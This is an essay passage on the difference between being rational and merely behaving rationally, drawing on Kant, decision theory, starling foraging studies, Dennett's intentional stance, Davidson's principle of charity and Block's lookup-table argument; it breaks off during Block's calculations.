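# Intrinsic and apparent rationality: what separates an agent that is rational from one that only behaves rationally

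## What it means to call an agent rational

A woman about to leave her house believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, so she takes an umbrella. Across the street, a motor opens an awning over a café terrace because a sensor has registered rising humidity. Both responses suit the weather, but most people would call only the woman rational and would just say that the awning works.

Philosophers disagree about what this difference is, and some doubt that it is substantial. Apparent rationality is behaviour that fits a standard of rationality, whatever produces it. The woman and the awning both show it, so "apparent" does not mean fake. Intrinsic rationality is rationality that an agent has because of its own inner states and processes, whether or not anyone interprets it as rational. Neither term is standard, and authors draw overlapping but not identical contrasts under various names. The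 biologist Alex Kacelnik separates three meanings that different disciplines give to "rationality", and the philosopher John Searle contrasts intrinsic with "as-if" intentionality. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues use two notions of rationality when they ask about language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text.

### Rational, irrational, arational

According to the University of Leeds' *What's the point in being rational?*, to call something rational is to appeal to some framework that an action, an agent or an attitude can meet or fall short of. Things to which the framework doesn't apply are arational. A toaster that burns the bread works badly, but it is arational because it has broken no rule of reason. A person who believes that the bank is open on Saturdays, and also believes that it is closed on Saturdays, is irrational because the framework applies to her and she falls short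 of it.

"Rational" therefore has two senses, which *Rationality and higher-order intentionality* distinguishes by their opposites. The word contrasts with "non-rational" in the phrase "rational animal" and with "irrational" in its evaluative sense. The muddled bank customer is rational in the first sense, since otherwise there would be nothing to criticise.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" and adapted a case from Freud to show how much reason an irrational act can contain. A man walking in a park finds a branch on the path and throws it into a hedge so that no one trips over it. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may stick out of the hedge and endanger people there, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Suppose he judges all along that the trip is not worth the time and trouble. He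 still has a reason for going back, since he wants to remove a danger, but he breaks his own principle of doing what he thinks best, everything considered. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. Only an agent with such a principle can be irrational in this way, so a gust of wind that blew the branch back onto the path would not be.

Meeting the standard is also a matter of degree. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, points out that the logician Gottlob Frege was not irrational for building arithmetic on axioms that contradict one another, because the contradiction was hard to find. He also argues that the border with the arational is unclear, because if someone's attitudes grew less and less coherent, at some point it would no longer be clear that there was an agent at all. On this view, which he describes as the majority one, an irrational belief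 is always a departure from a largely rational pattern. Other philosophers reply that there is no limit to how irrational a believer can be.

### Beliefs, desires and experience

The standard applies first to states of mind. To believe something is to take it to be the case, and to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to bring it about or to welcome it. Both are attitudes towards a content. In Ludwig's example, a patient believes that she will get well and also desires to get well, so she has two different attitudes towards the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo, who believes that the earth moves, and Pia, who hopes that it will rain. Philosophers call a state that is about something in this way an intentional state, and they call the aboutness intentionality. Intentions in the everyday sense are only one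 kind of intentional state.

Beliefs can be rational or irrational because they have content, and the content of one belief can support or rule out the content of another. For anyone who wants to stay dry, the beliefs that it will rain and that umbrellas keep off rain together support taking an umbrella. A toothache neither supports nor contradicts anything. It is a case of phenomenal consciousness, or experience, which means that there is something it is like to have it. Someone can have beliefs while having no experience, at least for a while. A person in dreamless sleep, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. It is much harder to say whether something that never had any experience could believe anything, and philosophers disagree about it.

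The humidity sensor is hard to classify. Its reading rises and falls with the moisture in the air, and an engineer will readily say that it "thinks" rain is coming. One of the main points in dispute is whether the reading is about rain in the way the woman's belief is, or only in a manner of speaking.

### Coherence and reasons

Suppose that something does have beliefs, desires and intentions. There are then two standards for judging them.

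Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. We can tell that these beliefs cannot all be true without knowing anything about his cooking. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of believing or doing something. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse race fails to do this, even if her attitudes are coherent, because there are strong reasons against the bet.

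Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, defend the view that responding to evidence and having coherent beliefs are different kinds of rationality. Suppose Tom mistakenly believes, against strong evidence, that he is Superman, and also believes that Superman can fly. After several failed attempts to fly, he believes that he cannot. He seems to have made a second mistake, but his evidence supports the new belief, so the mistake must be that his beliefs conflict. Tom's brother Tim also thinks that he is Superman, and concludes that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in one respect, because he has two beliefs that defy the evidence where Tom has one, but more rational in another, because his beliefs are coherent. A single standard can't easily account for both judgments.

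An observer needs different information to apply each standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judging whether it is reasonable for you to intend to go to medical school requires knowing what you know about your chances, the costs and the career. But if you intend to go, believe that going requires an entrance exam, and do not intend to take the exam, you are incoherent whatever your circumstances. People who disagree about the facts can still agree that someone is incoherent. A socialist and a libertarian, for example, will both find fault with someone who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate, though they will want him to give up different beliefs. However, the observer must know which attitudes the agent has, and that may be the hardest thing to find out about an unfamiliar sort of agent.

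Saying that a rational agent responds to reasons is also imprecise, because the agent may not know the facts. Fogal and Worsnip start from Bernard Williams's case in which you want a gin and tonic, but the glass in front of you contains petrol. In one version, a barman has poured it in answer to your order, and it looks and smells like gin. In another, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells like petrol, but you still believe it contains gin. Relative to the facts, you have strong reason to leave the glass alone in both versions. Relative to your beliefs, you have strong reason to drink in both. Relative to your evidence, you should drink in the bar and refrain in the garage. Fogal and Worsnip think that substantive rationality depends on your reasons relative to your evidence, which seems right because drinking is foolish in the garage but merely unlucky in the bar.

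Some philosophers accept only one standard. Some of them, including John Broome, use "rational" only for coherence. They argue that whether someone is rational depends only on her mind, whereas reasons often lie outside it. For example, salmonella in a piece of fish is a decisive reason not to eat it, but a diner who has no idea it is there is not irrational to eat the fish. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that only the reasons within a person's evidence count. Other philosophers try to derive coherence from reasons. They propose that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when at least one of them must lack adequate support, whatever the agent's situation. Contradictory beliefs fit this proposal well because no body of evidence supports both.

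This proposal has difficulty with cases where reasons permit more than one response. Your evidence might permit a credence (a strength of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that it will not. Then 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain are each permissible, but together they add up to 1.01, which is incoherent. A defender of the proposal could deny that evidence ever permits more than one credence, but that is a large claim to accept for the sake of the theory. I think the case for two standards is stronger.

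 Either way, both standards presuppose an agent with attitudes to assess, and neither yet explains how the attitudes came about.

### Conforming to a reason and being guided by it

A person can do what she has reason to do, but only by luck or for the sake of something else. Suppose rain is coming, and a woman takes her umbrella only because it matches her coat. The rain gave her a reason to take the umbrella, but that isn't why she took it.

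Kant gave the classic statement of this contrast in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Everything in nature, he wrote, works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, on principles. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any conception of it, whereas someone who keeps a promise because she thinks promises are binding acts on a principle she has in mind. Kant identified this capacity to act on principles with having a will.

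Kant's best-known example is a merchant who charges every customer the same price, including children. The merchant does what duty requires, but he does it because fair dealing is good for business. Kant concluded that he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Unlike the stone, the merchant still acts on a principle, one of prudence. Something can therefore conform to a reason without being guided by it either by acting on a different reason, which only a rational agent can do, or by acting on no reason at all.

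Kant's explanation of why this matters for morality also applies to reasons in general. He calls conformity without the right ground "contingent and precarious", because a motive unrelated to duty will sometimes produce the dutiful act and sometimes its opposite. The merchant will charge honest prices only while doing so is profitable, and likewise the awning will open for steam from a dishwasher.

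On the simplest account of being guided by a reason, the consideration that justifies an act must also motivate it. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, argues that this match is not enough. He describes a shopkeeper who wants a reputation for goodness and therefore attends to whatever makes a price fair. Fairness both justifies his prices and motivates him, but only as a means to profit. One might then require that the consideration motivate the agent not merely as a means to something else. Safaei responds with a case from Paulina Sliwa in which Jean drives a friend who has missed her bus to an important meeting, simply to spare her embarrassment. That is a good reason, and on this occasion a decisive one. But if Jean would have done the same even with a weightier reason against it, her motive matches her reason only by accident.

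Safaei thinks an agent can respond to a reason without believing or knowing that she has it. Young children respond to reasons before they have the concept of a reason, and adults constantly do so without thinking about what they ought to do. Following Errol Lord, he explains this ability as a kind of know-how. On this view, an agent responds to a reason when her act manifests a competence at using that kind of reason to act in that way. This is a more plausible description of ordinary life than one that requires explicit principles, but it makes it harder to draw a sharp line around rational agents. The less reflection the account requires, the more explanation it needs of why a well-built device, which also gets things right reliably, lacks the competence.

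### What makes an agent rational, and how anyone could tell

Arguments about rationality often confuse two questions. The constitutive question is which facts about an agent make it rational. The evidential question is how an observer could find out whether those facts obtain. For example, a jeweller can tell whether a ring is gold by weighing it or testing it with acid, but what makes it gold is the kind of atom in it, not passing the acid test.

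Kant sharply separated the question of what acting from duty is from the question of whether anyone has done it. He was confident about the first, but he held that experience can never establish with certainty that a single human action was done from duty, because moral worth depends on inner principles that nobody sees. Even after the most searching self-examination, a person cannot rule out that some hidden impulse of self-love was the real cause of what she did.

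There may be a fact about whether an agent is rational even when the evidence doesn't settle it, and a clear account of what rationality is doesn't by itself provide a test for it. A philosopher may think that rationality consists in the right inner causes and still regard behaviour as excellent evidence of them, as people do with one another every day. The gap between evidence and fact is narrower for those who hold that rationality is only a pattern of behaviour, since anyone who has observed enough of the pattern has observed rationality itself.

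## Rationality defined by behaviour alone

Many economists, biologists and AI researchers define rationality by what an agent does, regardless of its inner workings. This is useful because choices are easier to observe than reasoning, and one definition can cover people, birds, companies and software. But the definition may also include agents that only behave rationally.

### Three meanings of "rational"

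Kacelnik coined three terms for rationality in 2006 because researchers who asked whether animals are rational were often asking different questions. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) restates them. PP-rationality, used in philosophy and psychology, concerns the process of reasoning, so a belief is rational if the agent formed it in response to appropriate reasons. E-rationality, from economics, requires consistent choices, however the agent arrives at them. B-rationality, from biology, is behaviour that maximises fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes.

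When a male lion drives out a pride's previous males and kills their cubs, the lionesses become fertile again sooner and he fathers more young. His behaviour can be B-rational, but it is not PP-rational, because nobody supposes that he worked this out. A plant that grows more root in the richer of two patches of soil also meets the fitness criterion, and it can be E-rational too if it allocates its roots consistently. It is harder to explain why the criterion should apply only to whole organisms, because a stomach that releases acid when food arrives also serves its owner's reproduction, and natural selection shaped it too.

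Companies have no genes to pass on, so B-rationality doesn't literally apply to them, but Veit notes that economists often usefully treat them as single rational agents. Whether a company itself reasons, beyond the reasoning of its directors, is a separate question. A monk who reasons his way to celibacy may be PP-rational but do very badly by the standard of fitness.

The two behavioural standards can also conflict. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) credits Kacelnik and his co-workers with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient because a bird that always chose the smaller of two meals would be consistent but could starve.

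### How economists read utilities off choices

An economist who wants to know what Ana prefers can watch what she picks. Preferences inferred in this way are called revealed preferences, and they must meet two conditions before anyone can turn them into numbers. Completeness means that for any two options, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. In symbols:

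A ≿ B and B ≿ C together imply A ≿ C.

If Ana prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, an economist can assign the three options the utilities 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 7 and 1 would work equally well, because so far only the order matters.

To learn how much more she likes the concert, the economist needs choices that involve risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, including the two above, then she chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility:

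EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose we assign the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0. We then offer Ana a choice between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the film has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict a choice she hasn't yet made. An even chance of the film or staying home has a utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so she should prefer a 40% chance of the concert, which has a utility of 0.40. If she doesn't, she has violated one of the axioms.

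In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the method to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities, which are common, so that we can infer an agent's credences as well as her utilities from her choices. *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake* (Tiefensee, 2015) gives the resulting definition: a rational agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, relative to her own subjective probabilities. The definition leaves open what she wants. It also doesn't imply that she calculates anything, because a utility function is only a mathematical representation of her preferences, so the film's 0.7 summarises Ana's choices and is not an amount of pleasure.

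### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose Ben prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry tart, and the tart to an apple. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, since the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the tart's, and the tart's higher than the apple's.

They can also cost him money. Ben starts with the tart and pays a penny to swap it for the banana. He pays another penny to swap the banana for the apple, and a third to swap the apple for the tart. He now has what he started with and is three pence poorer, though each trade got him something he preferred. After a hundred rounds he has lost £3.

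The argument is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that Ben considers each trade on its own. If he sees where the trades are leading, he can refuse one. Philosophers have therefore looked for a deeper reason to require transitivity. Davidson compared preference to length. We could not measure length with numbers if "longer than" went in a circle, and he argued that we should likewise try hard to interpret people's preferences as transitive. As Veit reports, the economist Paul Anand preferred a comparison with sport, where the top team can lose to a lower-ranked side with the right line-up against it. Anand's comparison shows that a relation between pairs can make sense even if it goes in a circle, but not that Ben is wise to keep paying.

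Transitivity only constrains choices that an agent makes in the same state, so choices made in different states can appear to form a cycle without violating it. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee immediately after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. She is hungry at the first choice and full at the other two.

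Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the same thing explained some reports of irrational animals. Economists also expect a preference between two options to stay the same when an inferior third option is added, yet several experimenters had found that such a "decoy" changed what animals chose. Experimenters can tell a person what the options are, but a bird has to learn about them by feeding, so a bird that trains with a more generous decoy has eaten more by the time of the test.

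The researchers gave European starlings a choice between a larger meal and a shorter wait. In a first experiment they used no decoys, only extra food in amounts that mimicked the effect of training with one decoy or the other. The birds favoured the larger meal more strongly when they had eaten less. The researchers then trained two groups of six starlings with the decoys. In the group whose intake they left alone, preferences tended to shift in the same direction (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). In the other group they evened out the birds' intake with supplementary food and detected no shift (p = 0.68). The groups were small, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Still, hunger explains the results of both experiments, including the one without decoys.

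### Starlings that walk or fly for food

Consistency is a weak requirement, and biologists usually test the more specific prediction that an animal's behaviour maximises a particular quantity, which they call a "currency". Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, tested three currencies on four starlings that could get food by walking or by flying. Flying brings in food faster than walking but uses more energy.

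If G is the energy in the food, C the energy spent getting it and T the time taken, the three candidates are:

- gross rate of gain, G/T, which ignores the cost of the work;
- net rate of gain, (G − C)/T;
- efficiency, G/C, which ignores time.

The predictions can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a food item contains 20 units of energy. Getting it by flying takes 10 seconds and uses 12 units, while walking uses 0.2 units per second. A bird that maximised gross rate would switch from walking to flying when the walk took more than 10 seconds, because flying would then be faster. Flying yields a net rate of (20 − 12)/10 = 0.8 units per second, and walking yields the same when it takes 20 seconds, so a bird that maximised net rate would switch at 20 seconds. A bird that maximised efficiency would walk for up to 60 seconds, at which point walking would also use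 12 units.

To find this switching point, the experimenters set the amount of flying that earned one reward at 11 levels. At each level they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds were indifferent between walking and flying, then compared that amount with each currency's prediction. The net rate of gain fitted clearly better than its rivals, both in the general pattern and in the actual numbers.

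However, the birds foraged for only a fraction of the time available, and none of the three currencies explains why they rested so much. *To walk or to fly?* suggests two explanations. One is that predators and other dangers affect the choice between foraging and resting, but hardly differ between walking and flying. The other is that the work needed for each reward was predictable, which it seldom is in the wild. In that case, the explanation may lie in how the birds' decision mechanism works rather than in what it is good for, and studying behaviour alone would not be enough to understand why the birds rested.

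### The rational agent in AI, and "as if" models

AI researchers adopted a behavioural definition early. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) explains that the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, classifies the field's aims by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and whether the standard is human or rational. An agent behaves rationally if it acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain. Correct inference is one way to do that, but a reflex sometimes works better, as when someone pulls her hand from a hot stove without deliberating first.

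"Best" here means best according to a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. Russell distinguished several standards an agent might meet. A perfectly rational chess program would always play the best move. A calculatively rational one would find the best move eventually, perhaps long after its clock had run out. A program has bounded optimality if it does at least as well as any other program could on the same hardware. This last standard takes the decision process into account, but only through its results.

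By this definition, even the café awning might count as rational. If we judge it by how dry the tables stay, and it can detect only humidity, then opening when humidity rises may be its best available policy.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that maximising utility is not enough to count as rationality. Its first argument is that a standard of good action based on utility is an ethical standard, so defining rationality this way would make it impossible to act rationally but unethically. This is unconvincing, because a performance measure can reward anything, including successful burglary. The second argument is better. In ordinary use, "rational" has to do with reasons and with being able to justify what one does, so a definition that drops this connection describes something other than rationality.

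The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known answer to such complaints in 1953, arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He said that firms behave as if they had full information and calculated how to maximise profit, although real managers don't work that way. He made the same point about the leaves of a tree, which grow as if each were deliberately seeking as much sunlight as it could get, given the position of its neighbours.

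Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, calls an assumption accurate if it correctly describes the behaviour, and realistic if it is based on the behaviour's actual causes. "A behaves as if it were B" can be accurate even when A is not B, but it never explains why A behaves that way. Some "as if" claims are not even accurate. An economist may assume that people optimise, knowing that they don't, because the details of individual behaviour don't affect the result she cares about. So whether Friedman's defence works depends on the case. It works well for starlings choosing between walking and flying, but badly for starlings choosing whether to forage at all. It often fails for people too, since, according to Veit, economic models that assume transitive preferences frequently mispredict human choices.

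By saying that firms behave "as if" they calculated, Friedman also allows that whether they do calculate is a further question, which he leaves unanswered. That is sensible for an economist who wants to predict prices. It doesn't support the stronger claim that being rational is nothing more than behaving rationally, because the words "as if" would then be redundant.

Tiefensee thinks the phrase is out of place for a different reason. Following Davidson, she argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only if we find her largely rational, so an agent cannot merely behave as if she were rational. Even if she is right, her argument doesn't settle the cases of the starling and the awning, because it is in doubt whether they have beliefs and desires at all.

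### Does everything maximise something?

The most serious objection to the behavioural definition is that it may be trivial. A man who taps every lamp post three times on his way to the station and misses his train has maximised utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of things he did and 0 to every other possible sequence. A stone rolling down a hill maximises utility in the same way. If some utility function fits whatever happens, we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it maximises utility.

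Defenders can cite Ben's circular preferences as a conflict with the theory, but the conflict exists only if "apple" means the same thing at every trade. Someone determined to save Ben's rationality can remove the circle by saying that an apple offered in place of a banana is a different option from an apple offered in place of a tart, or that Ben's state changes after every swap. This is uncomfortably similar to the explanation that rescued the diner with the lamb and the ice cream, except that an observer can check hunger independently. Schuck-Paim and colleagues changed how much their birds had eaten and saw the preferences change, whereas the only evidence for Ben's changing states is the choices they are supposed to explain.

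The best reply to the objection is to say what the agent is supposed to maximise before looking at what it does. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) contrast psychologists and economists, who often work out the utility from observed behaviour, with foraging theorists, who choose the currency in advance by reasoning about how foraging affects fitness. A theory that fixes the currency in advance can fail, as two of the three currencies did in the experiment with walking and flying. AI researchers can do the same by stating the objective first. If a chess program is supposed to win and keeps losing, they cannot then say that it was maximising something else.

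So the reply answers the charge of triviality, as long as biologists separately test any goal they add after a failed prediction. When the starlings rested more than any currency predicted, nobody concluded that they were irrational. The researchers suggested, reasonably, that the birds might also be avoiding predators, but that hypothesis needs its own test.

A harder problem is that things with no claim to rationality can also pass the test. When a ray of light crosses from air into water, it bends, and the path it follows between two points is the quickest one available. A physicist can state this "goal" in advance and derive the exact angle, and the prediction will be at least as good as any in foraging theory, yet nobody thinks light is rational. A testable goal therefore isn't enough. A defender of the behavioural definition can't solve this by requiring that the agent choose its own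 goal, because that would exclude starlings, which didn't choose theirs, and chess programs, whose objectives are written by engineers.

One possible answer is that we don't need goals to predict the path of light, because the laws of optics predict it just as well without them, but we do need them to predict what a starling or a chess player will do. This is the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance, which makes rationality depend on what we need in order to predict a system.

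## The view that good prediction is all there is to being rational

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held, roughly, that a thing has beliefs and desires, and is rational, if assuming that it is rational lets us make reliable predictions about its behaviour that we could not easily make otherwise. The last condition separates a chess player from a ray of light, whose path we can easily predict without assuming that it is rational. If this view is right, nobody could examine the insides of a thing that meets these conditions and discover that it had only seemed rational.

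### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three strategies for doing this, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every component to the printed reply. Nobody would attempt this, because there are too many variables, but the physical stance works well for predicting breakdowns. A little physics is enough to tell that a flooded computer will not play.

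Someone who takes the design stance predicts what a system will do from what its parts are designed to do. If she has a computer's program, she can work out the computer's move by following the instructions herself, without knowing what the chips are made of. She assumes each part does its job, so she will be wrong if one fails. Most of us take this stance towards an alarm clock, which we expect to ring at seven because we set it for seven.

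Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance:

1. Treat the computer as a rational player.
2. Work out its goals, such as giving checkmate, winning pieces and defending its own.
3. Work out what information it has about the rules, the position and perhaps its opponent.
4. Find the move that best serves those goals given that information, and predict that move.

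If your bishop attacks the computer's queen, you expect the queen to move out of danger, even if you know nothing about the program. The prediction depends on what you think the computer knows, so Dennett's might change if he thought it had information about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The method also fails when the program has a flaw, or when its human opponent isn't good enough to find the best move. This last limit matters more today, because ordinary chess programs play better than any human. A weak player can still be very confident that such a program will win, though she can rarely predict its next move.

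For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against a chess computer, the design stance when she improves it and the physical stance when she repairs it, without contradicting herself. She can also refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer at all, as long as she is willing to "accept its checkmates".

The stance has to assume that the agent is rational because we can't predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires alone. Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. We expect it to go right. But if we credited it with a belief about the cat and a desire to avoid cats, and left open whether it would act rationally on them, we would have no reason to expect it to go one way rather than the other.

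When such a prediction fails, we first suppose that the mouse didn't see the cat, or was hungrier than we thought, and only later doubt that it is rational. If the failures continue, we can add special rules. Dennett imagines a creature that reasons correctly from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" about some subjects but not others. We could list the subjects, but prediction takes more work with each exception, and after enough of them we would do better to drop the assumption of rationality and study how the creature works. This gives Dennett a natural way to separate irrational agents, which we can predict from the intentional stance with a few exceptions, from arational things, for which the stance isn't worth taking.

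Dennett also admits that the stance takes rationality for granted and so cannot explain it. A psychologist who writes that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has assumed that something in the brain is intelligent enough to read it. Dennett calls this assumption a loan of intelligence, because the psychologist must eventually replace it with a description of a mechanism that does the reading. So he thinks inner workings matter a great deal for explaining intelligence. Whether they also determine who has it is a separate question.

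### From useful predictions to real patterns

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can predict the chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. Ten years later, in "True Believers", he made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably across a wide range of situations is a believer in the fullest sense.

This doesn't make everything a believer. Someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to be in the middle of the room and believes it is already there. The prediction will come true, but the talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing to what we already knew about heavy furniture. The same goes for the ray of light. The café awning comes closer to counting as a believer, since "it thinks rain is coming" does yield a prediction. But it yields only one, and anyone who knows about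 the humidity sensor can make it without mentioning thoughts. Dennett placed such simple devices at the bottom of a continuous scale that has people at the top.

One objection is that a useful assumption can be false. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the earth, although no such sphere exists. Perhaps beliefs and rationality are fictions of the same kind. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, reads Dennett in roughly this way, as treating a system as if it had beliefs purely to predict and explain it. But Dennett rejected the fictionalist label, as Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. He insisted that the intentional stance succeeds because it identifies "real patterns" in the world.

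He meant that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. For example, a row of 1,000 tiles might alternate between black and white except where the tiler made three mistakes. "Alternating, starting with black, with errors at 86, 412 and 730" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 colours. The pattern is real despite the errors, and it would be real even if nobody had noticed it.

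Behaviour can contain patterns of this sort too. Dennett asked his readers to imagine Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They could predict that the woman who wants to stay dry will take her umbrella from the stand, that she will borrow her neighbour's if the stand is empty, and that she will hold a newspaper over her head if the neighbour is out. Each prediction would need a new calculation. The Martians would be right every time, but they would miss what the cases have in common. Anyone who knows that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry can describe all three in one sentence.

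The intentional description also extends to new situations. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Someone then moves the bar an inch further. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it would take four steps and poke the empty air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes the bar delivers food, will expect a fifth step.

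This is a good answer to the charge of fiction. Unlike the navigators' sphere, the regularity in the woman's behaviour exists, and it doesn't depend on an observer. But it is a regularity in what she does, and intrinsic rationality was supposed to come from inner states and processes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the regularity itself needed explaining. In his view, everyday psychology predicts people so well because beliefs are real structures in the head, built from parts that can recombine as words do in sentences. As Shevlin notes, it follows that something could behave as a believer would and yet have no beliefs. Dennett replies that many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern, just as different tilers could lay the same row, and that there is no reason to make any one mechanism a condition of having beliefs.

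### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion by asking how anyone could come to understand a completely unfamiliar language. A traveller notices that the people on an island say "mala" whenever it starts to rain, and she guesses that it means "it is raining". She is assuming that they believe it is raining when it is. If they believed that the sun was shining, "mala" might mean "the sun is shining". What people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean, and the traveller can't observe either one separately. She can only work out what the islanders' words mean by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of them.

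This assumption is called the principle of charity. The name is misleading, because the traveller makes the assumption out of necessity rather than generosity. If she allowed that the islanders might be wrong about nearly everything, every translation would fit what they say equally well.

Davidson also concluded that the islanders, like anyone with beliefs, are largely rational. He thought that to have beliefs is to be someone an interpreter could in principle understand, and that an interpreter can understand only those she finds largely rational. Dennett makes a similar argument from evolution. He thinks that a capacity that produced mostly false beliefs would have no survival value and would not deserve to be called a capacity for belief.

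The weak point is Davidson's first premise. A codebreaker has to assume that the marks she is studying are a message before she can begin, but they may still be meaningless. Similarly, the traveller may have to assume that the islanders are rational even if they aren't. Davidson would answer that beliefs, unlike coded messages, are just what a fully informed interpreter would ascribe. That may be true, but it is the claim that someone like Fodor denies.

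Shevlin gives an example that supports Davidson: we might meet aliens with art and industry but without hunger, pain or any emotion we could recognise. We could probably learn to describe them without most of our psychological vocabulary, but it is hard to see how we could recognise them as intelligent agents without crediting them with some beliefs and desires. The example is better evidence about how we would recognise rational agents than about what makes them rational.

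Davidson and Dennett disagree about which agents have beliefs. Dennett applied the intentional stance to mice and chess computers, while Davidson held that only creatures with a language have beliefs.

### Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known argument against this approach describes a machine that behaves perfectly without understanding anything. Ned Block made the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can converse as well as a person, which Alan Turing had proposed as a test in 1950. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever, so his argument applies equally to rationality.

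Block first improves the view he wants to attack. Human judges are a poor measure of intelligence because they are gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He writes "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, still counts as intelligent.

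Block describes a machine built by programmers with unlimited time and money. They list every remark that someone could type at the start of an hour's conversation and write one sensible reply to each. They do the same for every remark that could follow each reply, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. The machine then only has to find the conversation so far in its table and print the reply stored there. It responds sensibly to anything typed during the hour, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

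His argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, then everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine is possible, at least in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
3. The machine would have the capacity.
4. The machine would not be intelligent.
5. So intelligence is not just that capacity.
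6. Since the machine's behaviour is faultless, what disqualifies it must be the way it produces that behaviour.

Block calls the second conclusion psychologism. It claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, including his machine's, rule out intelligence. It doesn't require every intelligent being to work as humans do. If we met Martians who wrote good films and scientific papers, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds were organised differently. Block also argues that the point applies beyond conversation. A being whose eyes worked like a film camera could receive only a finite number of different images in an hour, so programmers could in principle write a table for a robot's whole behaviour.

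The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person talking to it can choose from 1,000 remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn and 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 for the second. For the last it needs

1,000³⁰ = (10³)³⁰ = 10⁹⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the table would need the atoms of ten billion universes. Block's more realistic estimate is far larger. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

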